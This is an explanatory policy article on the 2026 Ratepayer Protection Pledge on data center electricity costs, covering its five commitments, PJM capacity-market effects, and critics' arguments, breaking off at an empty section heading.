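# Criticism of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on Data Center Power Costs

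## What does the Ratepayer Protection Pledge promise, and who has signed it?

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a short document that seven technology companies signed at the White House on March 4, 2026. In it, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI agreed to protect American electricity customers from price increases due to data centers. President Donald Trump had announced the pledge in his State of the Union address on February 24. A ratepayer is anyone who pays a utility for electricity, though in this debate the word mostly refers to households and small businesses. The pledge is voluntary, and critics have attacked it for that since the day it was signed. By August, more than 300 organizations had signed it, most of them utilities and rural electric cooperatives.

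A data center is a building or campus full of computer servers. The companies that run the largest ones, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, are called hyperscalers. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a primer for Congress (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), attributes about half of a data center's electricity use to the computing equipment and another 40% to cooling it. It cites a Department of Energy study in which American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of national consumption, and could use 521 to 843 terawatt-hours by 2030, or 9.5% to 15.3%. Supplying that much power requires new power plants and lines, and the pledge is about who pays for them.

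### The administration's reasons

In its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the White House argues that the country needs large data centers on its own soil for its economy and security. But it says that demand for electricity is surging, the grid is already under strain, and "the American people should not be footing the bill."

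Trump added a more practical reason at the signing. According to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable* (2026), he said that nobody could double the capacity of an old grid in months or years, so companies that wanted to build would have to supply their own power. He also said that energy demand would more than triple by 2035. The Department of Energy figures imply much smaller growth in total electricity use for the country as a whole, about a third by 2030, although data centers' own consumption could triple or quadruple.

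Trump also said the companies "need some PR help" because people think a new data center will push up their electricity prices. Some communities had turned data centers away for that reason, and he expected the pledge to change their minds. In *Trump admits the hyperscalers ‘need some PR help’*, Boak and Daly (2026) reported for the Associated Press (AP) that electricity prices had climbed 6.3% in a year, and that anger about them had helped Democrats win elections in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey in 2025. So the pledge was from the start partly meant to persuade communities that might otherwise reject data centers.

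### The five commitments

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* opens with President Trump calling on the companies to "build, bring, or buy" all the energy their data centers need, "paying the full cost of their energy and infrastructure, no matter what." The next sentence, which is worded a little differently, contains the companies' own commitment. They agree to protect consumers from price hikes due to data centers and to lower consumers' electricity costs in the long term, "including by" doing five things.

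The first commitment is to supply new power. Companies will build, bring or buy the generation needed for "their new energy demands" and pay its full cost, drawing on "new or otherwise additive power plants." The pledge doesn't define "additive," but it presumably means supply that would not have existed without the buyer, rather than output from an existing plant that would otherwise have gone to someone else. Where possible, the companies will also add capacity for the wider public.

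The word "buy" allows the companies more options than Trump described at the signing, when he said that they would make their own electricity and not take it from the grid. A company can build a power plant next to its data center and connect the two directly, which the industry calls behind-the-meter generation. It can also contract with a distant plant that feeds the grid while the data center draws power from the grid. Or it can buy from the local utility like any other customer, which Lawson and colleagues describe as the most common choice and the one most developers prefer. They cite an analysis by Michael Thomas of Cleanview, who found that only a quarter of planned data center capacity was meant to run on behind-the-meter power. About 2% of the behind-the-meter power that developers had announced was operating by mid-2026. A company that stays on the grid can still keep this commitment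 if it pays for enough new supply somewhere.

Second, companies will pay for all new "power delivery infrastructure upgrades" that their data centers require. This clearly covers the substation and the line to the site, but it also covers "adequate network upgrade costs." Network upgrades reinforce the shared grid farther away, where it is much harder to tell which customer made the work necessary. Nobody has defined "adequate." Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* pointed out that the White House had given no method for deciding whether a company had covered enough of its costs.

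The third commitment addresses the risk that a data center uses less power than its owner forecast. If a utility builds a plant for a customer who then cuts back or never arrives, it still has to recover the cost, and regulators may have to raise everyone else's rates. Under the pledge, companies will "voluntarily negotiate new, separate rate structures" with utilities and state governments wherever they build. They will pay those rates for the power and infrastructure brought online for them "whether they use the electricity or not," an arrangement known as take-or-pay. This is the closest of the five commitments to an ordinary contract clause, but a company cannot fulfil it alone, because the utility must agree to the rates and a regulator must usually approve them.

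Under the fourth promise, which has little to do with electricity bills, companies will hire from the communities where they build and set up training programs there. At the signing, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, announced one such program, a four-week course for fiber technicians in Ohio with a guaranteed job at the end.

Last, companies will coordinate with grid operators and, "whenever possible," make their on-site backup generators available when power is scarce. The federal government has since shown that it doesn't have to rely on voluntary cooperation for this. Lawson and colleagues report that on May 18 the Department of Energy issued an emergency order letting the mid-Atlantic grid operator direct data centers' backup generators to run as a last resort to prevent blackouts.

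None of the five comes with a dollar amount, a number of megawatts or a deadline.

### The proclamation

Trump signed a presidential proclamation announcing the pledge, while a representative of each company signed a copy of the pledge itself. Will Scharf, the aide who presented the papers, explained this at the signing, but accounts of the day often confuse the two documents.

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* uses stronger language than the pledge itself. In its preamble, the companies "guarantee that data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs," but the word "guarantee" does not appear in the pledge. Only two numbered clauses follow the preamble. In one, Trump proclaims that the pledge and its commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States." In the other, he records that seven companies have accepted its terms. Neither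 clause directs an agency to do anything or sets out what happens if household costs rise anyway.

### Who decides what electricity costs

The pledge makes a promise about electricity prices, but neither the president nor the signatories set those prices. Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and low-voltage distribution lines deliver it to customers. In the early 1900s, states gave each electric utility a monopoly over its territory. In return, the utility had to serve everyone there and get a state regulator's approval for its rates.

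The state utility commission still makes the final decision on most household rates, through a procedure called a rate case. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *General Rate Cases* describes a typical one: the utility asks for new rates, and the commission reviews its investments and expenses, then determines how much it may charge. Minnesota's commission does not regulate city-owned utilities, and it regulates cooperatives only if they ask. This matters for the pledge because cooperatives are now the largest group of signatories.

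The federal government oversees regional wholesale power markets and interstate transmission through the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). In these markets, which operate in much of the country, power plants compete to sell their output. The largest, PJM, covers all or part of 13 mostly mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, D.C. FERC does not oversee the wholesale market in most of Texas, because the grid there does not exchange power with its neighbors. According to FERC, retail sales to consumers are also outside its responsibility.

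A household's rate is the sum of wholesale power, transmission, and distribution costs, plus whatever else the state or local regulator allows. Four FERC commissioners were in the audience on March 4, and Trump called them the most powerful people in the country and asked them for approvals. But the separate rates in the third commitment are retail rates, for which a company has to deal with a utility and, in most cases, a state commission.

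### The July expansion

The White House responded to this difficulty by collecting more signatures. On July 23 Trump announced an expansion of the pledge at Environmental Protection Agency headquarters. The AP's *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026) cited White House figures from that day of 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers. The utilities included some of the country's biggest, such as NextEra Energy, Duke Energy, American Electric Power and Southern Company. Most of the remaining signatories were rural electric cooperatives, of which NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* counted 106.

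All 23 governors were Republicans. Democratic governors said the White House had not approached them, according to *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026). Anthropic, a large AI developer, was absent in March and is not on the later list. In February it had published its own commitments, which include paying the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers.

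The White House has since raised its figures. Its web page *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs* lists more than 300 organizations, which together account for about 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses and serve 263 million people. The count of organizations is a little high because American Electric Power and at least seven of its subsidiaries have separate entries, and several trade associations appear alongside their members. The 80% figure measures how much power the signatories deliver, and it would be the same even if none of them had changed a rate. At the July event, however, Trump said the plan was keeping rates in check for 80% of the country's power, according to Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Ratepayer Protect Pledge at the EPA* (2026).

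On the same web page, the White House responds to the objection that state regulators, buyers and sellers set power prices by saying that the pledge now has commitments from all of them. But the four groups it lists are governors, technology companies, power suppliers and data center developers, which leaves out state utility commissions.

### What a governor or a utility agrees to

The July version of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) repeats the five commitments and adds a paragraph, above the governors' names, pledging to implement the principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions." What each governor can do depends on the powers of the office. *What Gov. McMaster’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Could Mean for Your Electric Bill*, from AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, examines the case of Henry McMaster of South Carolina. A governor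 there cannot change a rate or a utility contract by signing a pledge, because the state's Public Service Commission approves the rates of investor-owned utilities. Customers would generally get protection only from a state law, an approved rate structure, a contract or a commission order.

The July addendum lacks the detail of an earlier statement by governors. In January 2026, the governors of the PJM states signed a statement of principles with the White House National Energy Dominance Council (2026). It was not binding either, but in it the governors agreed to "use all available authorities" to get their commissions to design rates that charge new data centers for new generating capacity, unless those data centers had secured their own or agreed to cut their power use when asked.

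A utility's signature is harder to interpret because the five commitments fit companies that build data centers. Some make little sense for a power supplier, such as negotiating a separate rate with the utility. The addendum has signature lines for governors only. The EPA (2026) described the expansion as extending the pledge's obligations to utilities, developers and states, but its release on the event did not specify what a utility would have to do. The utilities' announcements suggest that they did not expect to do much differently. PPL Corporation (2026), which owns utilities in Pennsylvania and Kentucky, called the pledge a set of "voluntary principles" consistent with its existing approach. The Minnesota Rural Electric Association's *Minnesota Cooperatives Sign Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) likewise described it as in line with principles the state's cooperatives had long held.

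## How do data centers raise other people's electricity bills, and which of those costs does the pledge cover?

A data center pays for its own electricity, but it can raise other customers' bills in four ways. The utility may spread the cost of new lines and plants over everyone. Extra demand may push up the market price of power. A project may shrink or fail after the utility has built for it. And the utility may sell the data center power at a discount. The pledge deals fairly well with failed projects and more vaguely with shared power lines. It is weakest on market prices, which account for the largest measured costs.

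### The four cost channels

For a century, utilities have built plants and lines and recovered the cost, plus a return for investors, through rates spread across all their customers. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, says in the Salata Institute's *The data center boom is colliding with the grid's hardest problems* (2026) that this made sense when population and the wider economy drove growth. Peskoe thinks it makes much less sense when a few very large companies cause billions of dollars in new costs to serve their own facilities.

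The expensive part is usually high-voltage transmission. According to the Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit that advises energy regulators, data centers rarely add to the cost of local distribution because every significant one connects at the transmission level. Peskoe puts PJM's recent regional transmission plans, largely for data centers, at more than $20 billion. According to a Union of Concerned Scientists report he cites, utilities in seven states had spent over $4 billion on transmission for data centers. Customers pay for a line over 20 to 40 years. Utilities have little reason to change who pays, since they earn a regulated return on infrastructure they own and often wouldn't earn the same return on a line they charged directly to one customer.

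Scarcity can raise bills even if no utility builds anything. PJM runs an energy market, where plants sell their output, and a capacity market, where it pays plants to be available in a future year whether or not they run. For the capacity market, PJM forecasts peak demand, normally three years ahead, and adds a reserve. It then accepts offers from power plants, starting with the cheapest, and in the simplest case pays every accepted plant the price of the last offer it needed. A small addition to demand can therefore raise the price of every megawatt. In July 2026, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts at $325 per megawatt-day, or $16.4 billion for the year (PJM, 2026). A price $100 higher would have added about $5 billion.

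How much of this reaches a household depends on the state. According to the Regulatory Assistance Project, capacity prices feed directly into standard rates in places that have separated power generation from the local utility, such as New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Ohio and northern Illinois. In the Chicago area, the supply rate rose by 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2025, mostly because of a PJM auction, adding $100 to $200 a year to most households' bills. A utility that owns enough plants or has already contracted for its power can largely avoid the auction price.

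Stranded costs arise when a utility builds for a customer who leaves early or never arrives. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, cite an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that as much as half of the large data center pipeline announced for 2026 might not materialize. After regulators approved stricter contract terms for the utility AEP Ohio, its projected data center demand fell from roughly 30 gigawatts to 13. Peskoe presumes the terms drove out some speculative projects. If the utility had built for all 30 gigawatts, the remaining customers might have had to pay for much of the excess.

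The fourth channel is the special contract. A utility and a large customer can negotiate a price instead of using the published rate, and regulators often review the terms confidentially. Eliza Martin and Peskoe, who studied nearly 50 regulatory proceedings for *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), argue that utilities can use these contracts to attract data centers with discounts and recover the shortfall from other customers. When the terms are confidential, this is hard to prove or disprove in any given case. But a discount doesn't hurt other customers if the data center still pays more than the extra cost of serving it, because the surplus helps pay for the rest of the system.

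### A worked example

Suppose a utility with one million households spends $2 billion on a power plant and lines for a single data center. Paying that off over 30 years, with a return of about 8% for investors, costs roughly $180 million a year. If everyone shares the cost, households pay 40% of it, other businesses 30% and the data center 30%. If the data center is gone, households and other businesses split the whole bill in the same 40:30 ratio, so households pay four-sevenths. The data center always pays for its own fuel.

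| What happens | Added cost per household per year |
|---|---|
| The data center pays in full for 30 years | $0 |
| All customers share the cost for 30 years | $72 |
| The data center pays in full, then leaves after five years and stops paying | $0 for 5 years, then $103 for 25 years |
| The data center leaves after five years, but its contract makes it pay for 15 | $0 for 15 years, then $103 for 15 years |
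| The data center stays for 30 years but gets a 20% discount | $21 |

An early departure costs each household about $2,570 over the 30 years, more than the $2,160 it would have paid if everyone had shared the cost from the beginning. The utility could reduce this cost by selling the plant's output to someone else. If those sales covered half of the annual cost, the $103 would fall to about $51. Peskoe describes contracts of 10 to 15 years as common, but even a 15-year contract covers only half of the period over which customers pay for the plant.

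The example leaves out the regional market. In a place like northern Illinois, a household could owe nothing for the plant and lines and still pay more for power.

### What the PJM market monitor has measured

The most detailed estimates of the market effect come from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. It compares each capacity auction's actual result with the result it calculates for the same auction without existing and forecast data centers. For the July 2026 auction, which sets capacity prices for the year starting in June 2028, its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total, or 38%, to data centers. For the last four auctions together, it attributes $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total, to them. The data center demand in PJM's forecasts grew from 7,927 to 21,470 megawatts over those four auctions.

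PJM's capacity price jumped from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/2025 to $269.92 for the following year, and it has been between $325 and $334 in the three auctions since, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). A temporary cap kept it from going higher, and PJM calculated that the July price would have been $554.72 without the cap, Techstrong IT reported. The cap also limits the measured effect of data centers, because once the price reaches it, more demand can't raise the price further.

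Most of the cost may come from data centers that don't exist yet. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) describes the monitor's analysis of the previous auction, in which forecasts of future data centers raised capacity prices by 61%, while existing and committed ones raised them by only 4%. If the forecasts are too high, customers are paying to keep power plants available for demand that won't arrive.

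Utilities in PJM have since lowered their large-load forecasts, Howland (2026) reported in early November in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. A special purchase of capacity, which PJM had planned at 6,800 megawatts, could shrink to as little as 630. Later that month, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December capacity auction until it removed data centers from the forecast, warning that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from forecast*). A lower forecast now won't undo the prices from earlier auctions. The monitor had already called the effect "irreversible" in March (Utility Dive, 2026).

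Households pay only part of the $6.3 billion. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Industrial Info Resources that the cost falls on all customers in PJM, and those include shops, factories and the data centers themselves. If all 21,470 megawatts of data center demand in the forecast materialized and were charged $325 per megawatt-day, data centers would owe about $2.5 billion for their own capacity, but any that didn't materialize would owe nothing.

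Capacity is also only one part of the cost of wholesale power. In the first seven months of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour, 46% more than a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics' August *Market Monitor Report* (2026) calculates that the price would have been $106.05 without the effect of data centers on the capacity market. The difference, $10.48, is 9% of the total. By contrast, the headline of E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026) attributes the entire first-quarter increase to data centers.

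The monitor's own breakdown doesn't support that headline. Energy accounted for about two-thirds of the increase from January through July, and capacity for 30%. In the first half of the year, 35% of the rise in energy prices came from fuel and other consumables, and 45% came from a penalty price that applies when a power line is over its limit and no generator can relieve it. Many of the violations on the largest affected lines happened during Winter Storm Fern in January, and Monitoring Analytics thinks PJM often triggers the penalty when it shouldn't.

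But 9% probably understates data centers' full effect. Utility Dive (2026) points out that the figure excludes whatever data centers add to energy and transmission prices, and Bowring says data centers have raised both. For example, several hours of line violations on May 26 occurred in Northern Virginia's Data Center Alley, the world's densest cluster of data centers.

The Regulatory Assistance Project blames the lag in supply on slow permitting, long waits for new plants to connect to the grid, and hurried changes to PJM's market rules. Only 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity cleared the July auction, according to Power Magazine. PJM attributed its shortfall in the previous auction to both supply chain problems and a surge in data center demand. The monitor's comparison removes data center demand but leaves the supply problems in place, so it assigns data centers the cost of a shortage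 they didn't cause alone.

### The 15 to 40% forecast and the 267% claim

Klaus and MacCarthy cite a projection by the consulting firm ICF that residential rates will rise by 15% to 40% by 2030 unless utilities charge data centers differently, and that rates at some utilities could double by 2050. The forecast covers the whole increase in rates, so it is of little use for estimating how much data centers contribute. Electricity prices rose 6.3% in the year before the pledge, and four more years at that pace would add about 28%, near the middle of ICF's range.

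A far larger figure, 267%, often appears without its context. Anya Draves, writing for the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, says that electricity prices have risen by as much as 267% over five years in states with many data centers, such as Virginia. The figure comes from a September 2025 Bloomberg News analysis of wholesale prices at individual points on the grid. In some places near data centers, wholesale power cost up to 267% more than it had five years earlier.

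The 267% figure was the top of a range of increases in local wholesale prices, and household bills didn't rise that much in any state. Those bills also include transmission, distribution and other charges, and many utilities buy power in advance or generate their own. The increase also looks larger because it is measured from 2020, when wholesale power was unusually cheap due to low pandemic demand and low natural gas prices. A price increase near a data center doesn't show that the data center caused it. Draves gives a 7.1% rise in prices for 2025, which is much closer to what an average customer would have noticed.

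### When data centers lower other people's rates

Much of a utility's spending, such as maintaining its poles, lines and plants, doesn't depend on how much electricity it sells. A large new customer can lower other customers' bills by taking on part of that cost. If the data center in the hypothetical above covered its own $180 million a year and paid another $35 million toward the existing grid, each household would save $20 a year.

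In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (2025), Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that growth in a state's electricity demand tended to reduce its average retail price between 2019 and 2024. This is good evidence that growth doesn't always make power more expensive. But the study looked at total demand, of which data centers are only a part, and it ended before PJM's capacity prices jumped in June 2025. Cheap power may also attract new customers, which would make growth appear to lower prices more than it does.

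Amazon commissioned a study of its own data centers from the consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics (E3). The study, *Tailored for Scale* (2025), compared what the data centers pay their utilities with what it costs to serve them, and found a surplus of about $3.4 million a year for a typical 100-megawatt facility. Amazon had an interest in that result, but it is plausible, because utilities do charge large customers more than the extra cost of serving them. This kind of comparison can't show whether data centers raise market prices, though, because a data center may pay its own utility more than it costs to serve while its demand raises the capacity price for millions of people who buy from other utilities.

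In *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission concluded that existing rates divided costs fairly between data centers and other customers. But it warned that by 2040, the new power plants and lines needed for further growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's bill from Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility.

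These findings are compatible. Data centers tend to lower other people's rates when the grid has spare capacity, new supply is cheap and quick to build, and the utility charges them at least what it costs to serve them. They tend to raise rates when the system is already short of power and each new plant costs more than the old ones. PJM is currently in the second situation, and its restructured states pass the market price on to households quickly. A utility elsewhere with spare capacity and a well-designed contract could truthfully tell its customers that a data center will save them money.

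### Which costs the pledge covers

Four of the pledge's five commitments apply to at least one of the ways data centers raise other people's bills. The fifth, a promise to hire and train local workers, does not.

| Source of higher bills | What companies promise | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Grid upgrades | To pay for the delivery upgrades their data centers require, including "adequate" network costs | How much of a shared line counts as theirs |
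| Scarcity | To build, bring or buy new supply, and to offer backup power when possible | When the supply must arrive |
| Stranded costs | To pay for power and infrastructure "whether they use the electricity or not" | How long they must pay, and who pays if they can't |
| Discounted contracts | To pay the full cost and negotiate separate rates | Who calculates the full cost, and whether anyone else may see the contract |

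The pledge's terms fit stranded costs best. Peskoe, who is otherwise skeptical of the pledge, thinks covering these costs "may be the most doable part" because utilities and states already use long-term contracts to do so. Klaus and MacCarthy are more optimistic about the pledge as a whole. They argue that separate rates and take-or-pay contracts could address cost sharing and stranded investment if states turn the promises into detailed rules.

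The pledge could make discounts harder to detect. The White House text allows a "separate rate structure" to be either a public tariff for all large customers or a private contract with one of them, and it doesn't require the terms to be published. If they weren't, outsiders would have to trust the utility and the company that the price covered the full cost.

The cost of shared transmission is hard to divide even when a company wants to pay its share. Suppose a utility replaces an aging line with a much larger one, partly for three new data centers and partly for a growing city. The utility could charge the data centers for the difference in cost between the larger line and a like-for-like replacement, or charge everyone according to their use at peak times. The two methods might produce very different amounts, and the companies could reasonably call either one "adequate." Peskoe expects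 any attempt to reopen the question to become "a big food fight" among industrial customers, consumer advocates and utilities. He knows of only one state, California, that may have required data centers to pay directly for transmission projects attributable to them. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that consumer advocates from five states complained in July that a FERC order on large loads in PJM had also failed to address who pays for network upgrades.

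The pledge sets no deadline for new supply, so a company could open a data center in 2027, finish a power plant for it in 2032, and claim to have kept its promise. For those five years, the data center would compete with other customers for power from existing plants. In PJM the competition starts even earlier, because the auction counts the data center's demand as soon as it enters the forecast. The new plant might eventually bring prices down, but other customers wouldn't get back the extra they had paid in the meantime.

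The meaning of "otherwise additive" could also be disputed. The law firm Perkins Coie takes it to mean net new capacity. That clearly includes a new plant, and probably an upgrade that gets more power out of an old one. It is less clear whether a company adds anything by paying to keep open a plant that might have closed. The payment preserves supply for the whole region if the plant would have shut down, but if the owner would have kept it running anyway, the company has only taken power that other customers were using.

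Even a plant that is clearly new may not supply power when the grid needs it most. Solar farms in PJM produced 21.4% of their maximum possible output in the first half of 2026, according to Utility Dive. A company could therefore match a 100-megawatt data center's consumption with a little under 500 megawatts of solar panels. But the data center would still need power from another source on a winter night, and capacity markets exist to cover that kind of demand. Backup generators could help, but the companies promise to offer them only "whenever possible," so PJM can't safely rely on that promise to buy less capacity.

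The hardest case is a price increase that no single company causes. A 300-megawatt data center would make up about 0.2% of the capacity that PJM bought in July. Its owner could pay every bill in full at the market price while having only a small effect on that price. Together, though, dozens of such data centers have added billions of dollars to other customers' costs. The pledge's opening promise to protect consumers from price hikes due to data centers covers this situation. But the commitments that follow it would prevent the increase only if the companies collectively brought enough dependable new supply before their demand reached the market.

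Bowring told Utility Dive in July that it was impossible for the companies to keep the pledge under PJM's current rules. He said the only way to do it would be to take data centers out of the regular capacity auction and hold a separate one for those that don't bring their own power. The companies can't create such an auction themselves, because PJM would have to propose it and FERC would have to approve it.

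## What did Ben Green and other critics argue, and how did the pledge's supporters answer?

Nearly every critic objected that the pledge was voluntary, though one group that welcomed it liked it for that reason. The critics agreed on little else. Some would have accepted a pledge with audits and fines, while others wanted companies to stop building data centers. The industry's defenders also disagreed among themselves, as some expected the pledge to make companies pay their share of power costs and others thought the companies already did.

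### Green's essay

Ben Green's *The Public is Getting Fed Up With Data Centers* (2026) appeared in Tech Policy Press on March 13, nine days after the signing. Green, an assistant professor at the University of Michigan's School of Information, argues in a single sentence that the pledge is unlikely to work because it is non-binding and doesn't specify the mechanisms for reaching its goals. He doesn't go through the five commitments or say which mechanisms are missing. He treats the signing mostly as a concession that public opinion has turned against data centers.

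Green spends most of the essay on the harm that data centers do. He argues that they raise electricity bills through shared upgrade costs and secret discounts. He says they also pollute, by keeping coal plants open in states such as West Virginia and Nebraska and by running gas generators, and use a lot of water in places that are short of it. In return, he says, communities get temporary construction work and a few lasting jobs, typically low-paid contract positions.

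He then tells Democrats to campaign against data centers, predicting that voters will reward candidates who do. His evidence includes Abigail Spanberger's win in the 2025 Virginia governor's race and Democratic victories in elections to Georgia's utility commission. But Spanberger's message was that data center companies should "pay their own way and their fair share," which is roughly what the pledge promises. Her win is better evidence that voters like that principle than that they want to stop construction.

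Green says there are "plenty of policies" that would limit data center growth and keep costs off the public, but he doesn't describe any. He mentions that voters are demanding moratoria, which are temporary bans on building data centers, but these wouldn't determine who pays for a new power line. He also criticizes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, for vetoing a bill that would have made data centers report their water use, but that bill wouldn't have determined who pays either.

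His boldest claim about bills is that consumer electricity rates near data centers have more than doubled in five years. In April he told the Harvard Gazette, in *Why are communities pushing back against data centers?* (2026), that bills there were rising "often by a factor of two or more." Public Citizen's *White House Asks Data Centers to Sign Non-Binding Pledge* puts the increase in residential bills at "upwards of 250%." These figures are probably all versions of the Bloomberg finding about wholesale prices, and they greatly overstate the increase for a typical household. Some customers have seen steep increases, though. Tom's Hardware's *Data center boom sends some wholesale electricity prices soaring* mentions a man from the Bloomberg article who receives disability payments and whose electricity costs had risen 80% in three years.

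### The 2025 Michigan report

Green based his list of harms on *What Happens When Data Centers Come to Town?* (2025), a report he had written with Terry Nguyen, a Michigan public policy graduate. Nguyen and Green used examples from nine states but didn't explain how they had chosen them. They summarized other people's work, mostly news articles, and collected no new data. According to the University of Michigan's *Growth of data centers requires new policies to mitigate local community impacts* (2025), the Michigan Environmental Justice Coalition, an advocacy group, collaborated on the report, and the Ford Foundation funds the program that produced it.

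Individual examples work reasonably well for jobs and coal. A data center developer in western New York, for example, was seeking at least $167 million in tax breaks for 200 jobs, or more than $800,000 per job. A coal plant in Omaha, Nebraska, that was due to close in 2023 was to stay open until at least 2026 because nearby data centers needed the power. A few cases can show that these things happen, but not how often.

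The evidence on electricity bills is much weaker, because Nguyen and Green mostly compare prices before and after a data center arrived. They point out that Michigan's residential rates rose 25% after the company Switch built a data center there. But overall consumer prices rose about 28% between 2017 and 2024, so Michigan's rates fell slightly after inflation. They also write that households sharing a grid with data centers have experienced higher rates in every state with data center tax breaks, but their source is a news article about a consultant's warning that bills could rise.

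Some of the figures are wrong. Nguyen and Green write that a data center can consume up to "2 megawatt hours of power," enough for 2,000 homes. A megawatt-hour is an amount of energy, so they presumably meant a constant draw of 2 megawatts. Even that is tiny by current standards. The data center planned in Saline Township, Michigan, would use 1.4 gigawatts, or 700 times as much. For water, they overstate the comparison, equating the 980 million gallons a year used by a Google data center in Iowa with the use of more than 4 million homes. That would be 245 gallons per home per year, but an American household uses that much in a few days at most.

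Studies with better methods don't support the claim that data centers raise rates wherever they go. The Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities, tried to correct for the possibility that data centers are built where power is already cheap. According to the American Public Power Association, it found that data centers had modestly lowered average retail rates over a period starting in 2015. USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* reports no clear relationship between a state's data center capacity and recent changes in its residential prices, but adds that data centers can raise prices in neighboring states through a shared market. That has clearly happened in PJM since 2025. Green's claim is therefore much better supported for PJM today than it was for the whole country when he and Nguyen made it.

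The local economics are also less one-sided than the 2025 report suggests. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026) acknowledges the risks but concludes that a large data center can be worth a lot to a community through property taxes and negotiated benefits.

Green had more specific policy ideas than his essay reveals. The 2025 report recommends several binding models, including a California bill, SB 57, that would have put data centers on a special rate with 12-year contracts and exit fees. Another, from Virginia, would have stopped utilities from charging other customers for distribution lines built for data centers, although local distribution is the part of the grid where data centers usually add the least cost. In the Harvard Gazette interview, Green called for repealing tax breaks, disclosing the terms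 of deals early, and writing contracts that keep the cost of grid upgrades off other customers' bills. These contracts resemble the ones the companies have promised to negotiate, but Green doesn't trust the companies to do so voluntarily.

### What other critics wanted

In *Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a Pinky Swear*, the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a progressive think tank, lists three measures that could have given the pledge some force: audits of energy consumption, fines for companies that don't comply, and public reporting. The Center for American Progress, another progressive think tank, published Trevor Higgins's *Trump's Voluntary 'Pledge' From Big Tech Offers No Real Protection*, which argues that unless every data center has to pay its share, companies can opt out or hide the effects of what they build.

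CEPR also argues that the administration could itself prevent companies from keeping the pledge. Google and Microsoft have long bought renewable power, but according to CEPR, the administration has said it won't approve new wind or solar projects. Not every project needs a federal permit, since that depends on its size and location, but a company that needed one for a wind farm would have to wait or build something else. Still, the government is asking companies to add supply quickly while ruling out some of the ways they could do it.

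The Sierra Club, an environmental group, was harsher in tone than in substance. In *Tech Companies Take Baby Steps to Address Affordability* (2026), published on the day of the signing, the group's Jeremy Fisher compares the pledge to asking a fox to guard the hen house. But a longer Sierra Club piece, *Just Vaporware*, calls it "a baby step towards real, concrete progress" and asks the companies to lobby for state rules that would hold them to it. It cites a Wisconsin utility's disclosure that data centers for Microsoft and Oracle would cost its other customers $1.5 billion unless the utility changed how it did business. The Sierra Club wants states to assign such costs to data centers, require them to buy new clean energy locally, and set stricter air permits.

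The Sierra Club also objects that the pledge does nothing about gas prices. A data center with its own gas plant still buys fuel in the same market as everyone else. If enough companies build such plants, gas becomes more expensive, and so does the electricity that other customers get from gas plants. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, similarly argued in July that data centers could raise fuel and wholesale power prices even if they built their own supply and paid for all of it. Neither group estimates the size of the effect. If they are right, this is another way companies could honor all five commitments and still break the opening promise.

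Jenna Ruddock, advocacy director at the media and technology group Free Press, argues in *Trump and Big Tech’s PR Campaign for Data Centers is Too Little* (2026) that companies burden others with more than electricity bills. Ruddock also points to public subsidies, which cost some states more than a billion dollars a year, and the health effects of air pollution. The article is particularly critical of secrecy, because companies such as Google and Microsoft often treat their energy and water use as trade secrets and local officials sign agreements not to disclose it. Connie Di Cicco of Georgia Conservation Voters told Ruddock that companies were asking to be trusted about bills but refusing to share simple details.

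Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, rejected the pledge before it was published. Its *Trump’s Expected SOTU ‘Rate Payer Protection Pledge’ on Data Centers Is Nonsense* (2026) calls for a halt to construction while researchers study whether the industry can operate responsibly, so enforcing the pledge would not have been enough to satisfy the group. It had already organized a letter from more than 230 organizations asking Congress for a national moratorium. In June it also opposed a House bill based on the pledge. Its *So-Called AI Data Center “Ratepayer Protection Act” is Egregious Handout* (2026) dismisses the bill as a "fig leaf," partly because lawmakers were considering it alongside measures to speed up data center construction.

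### The case for a voluntary pledge

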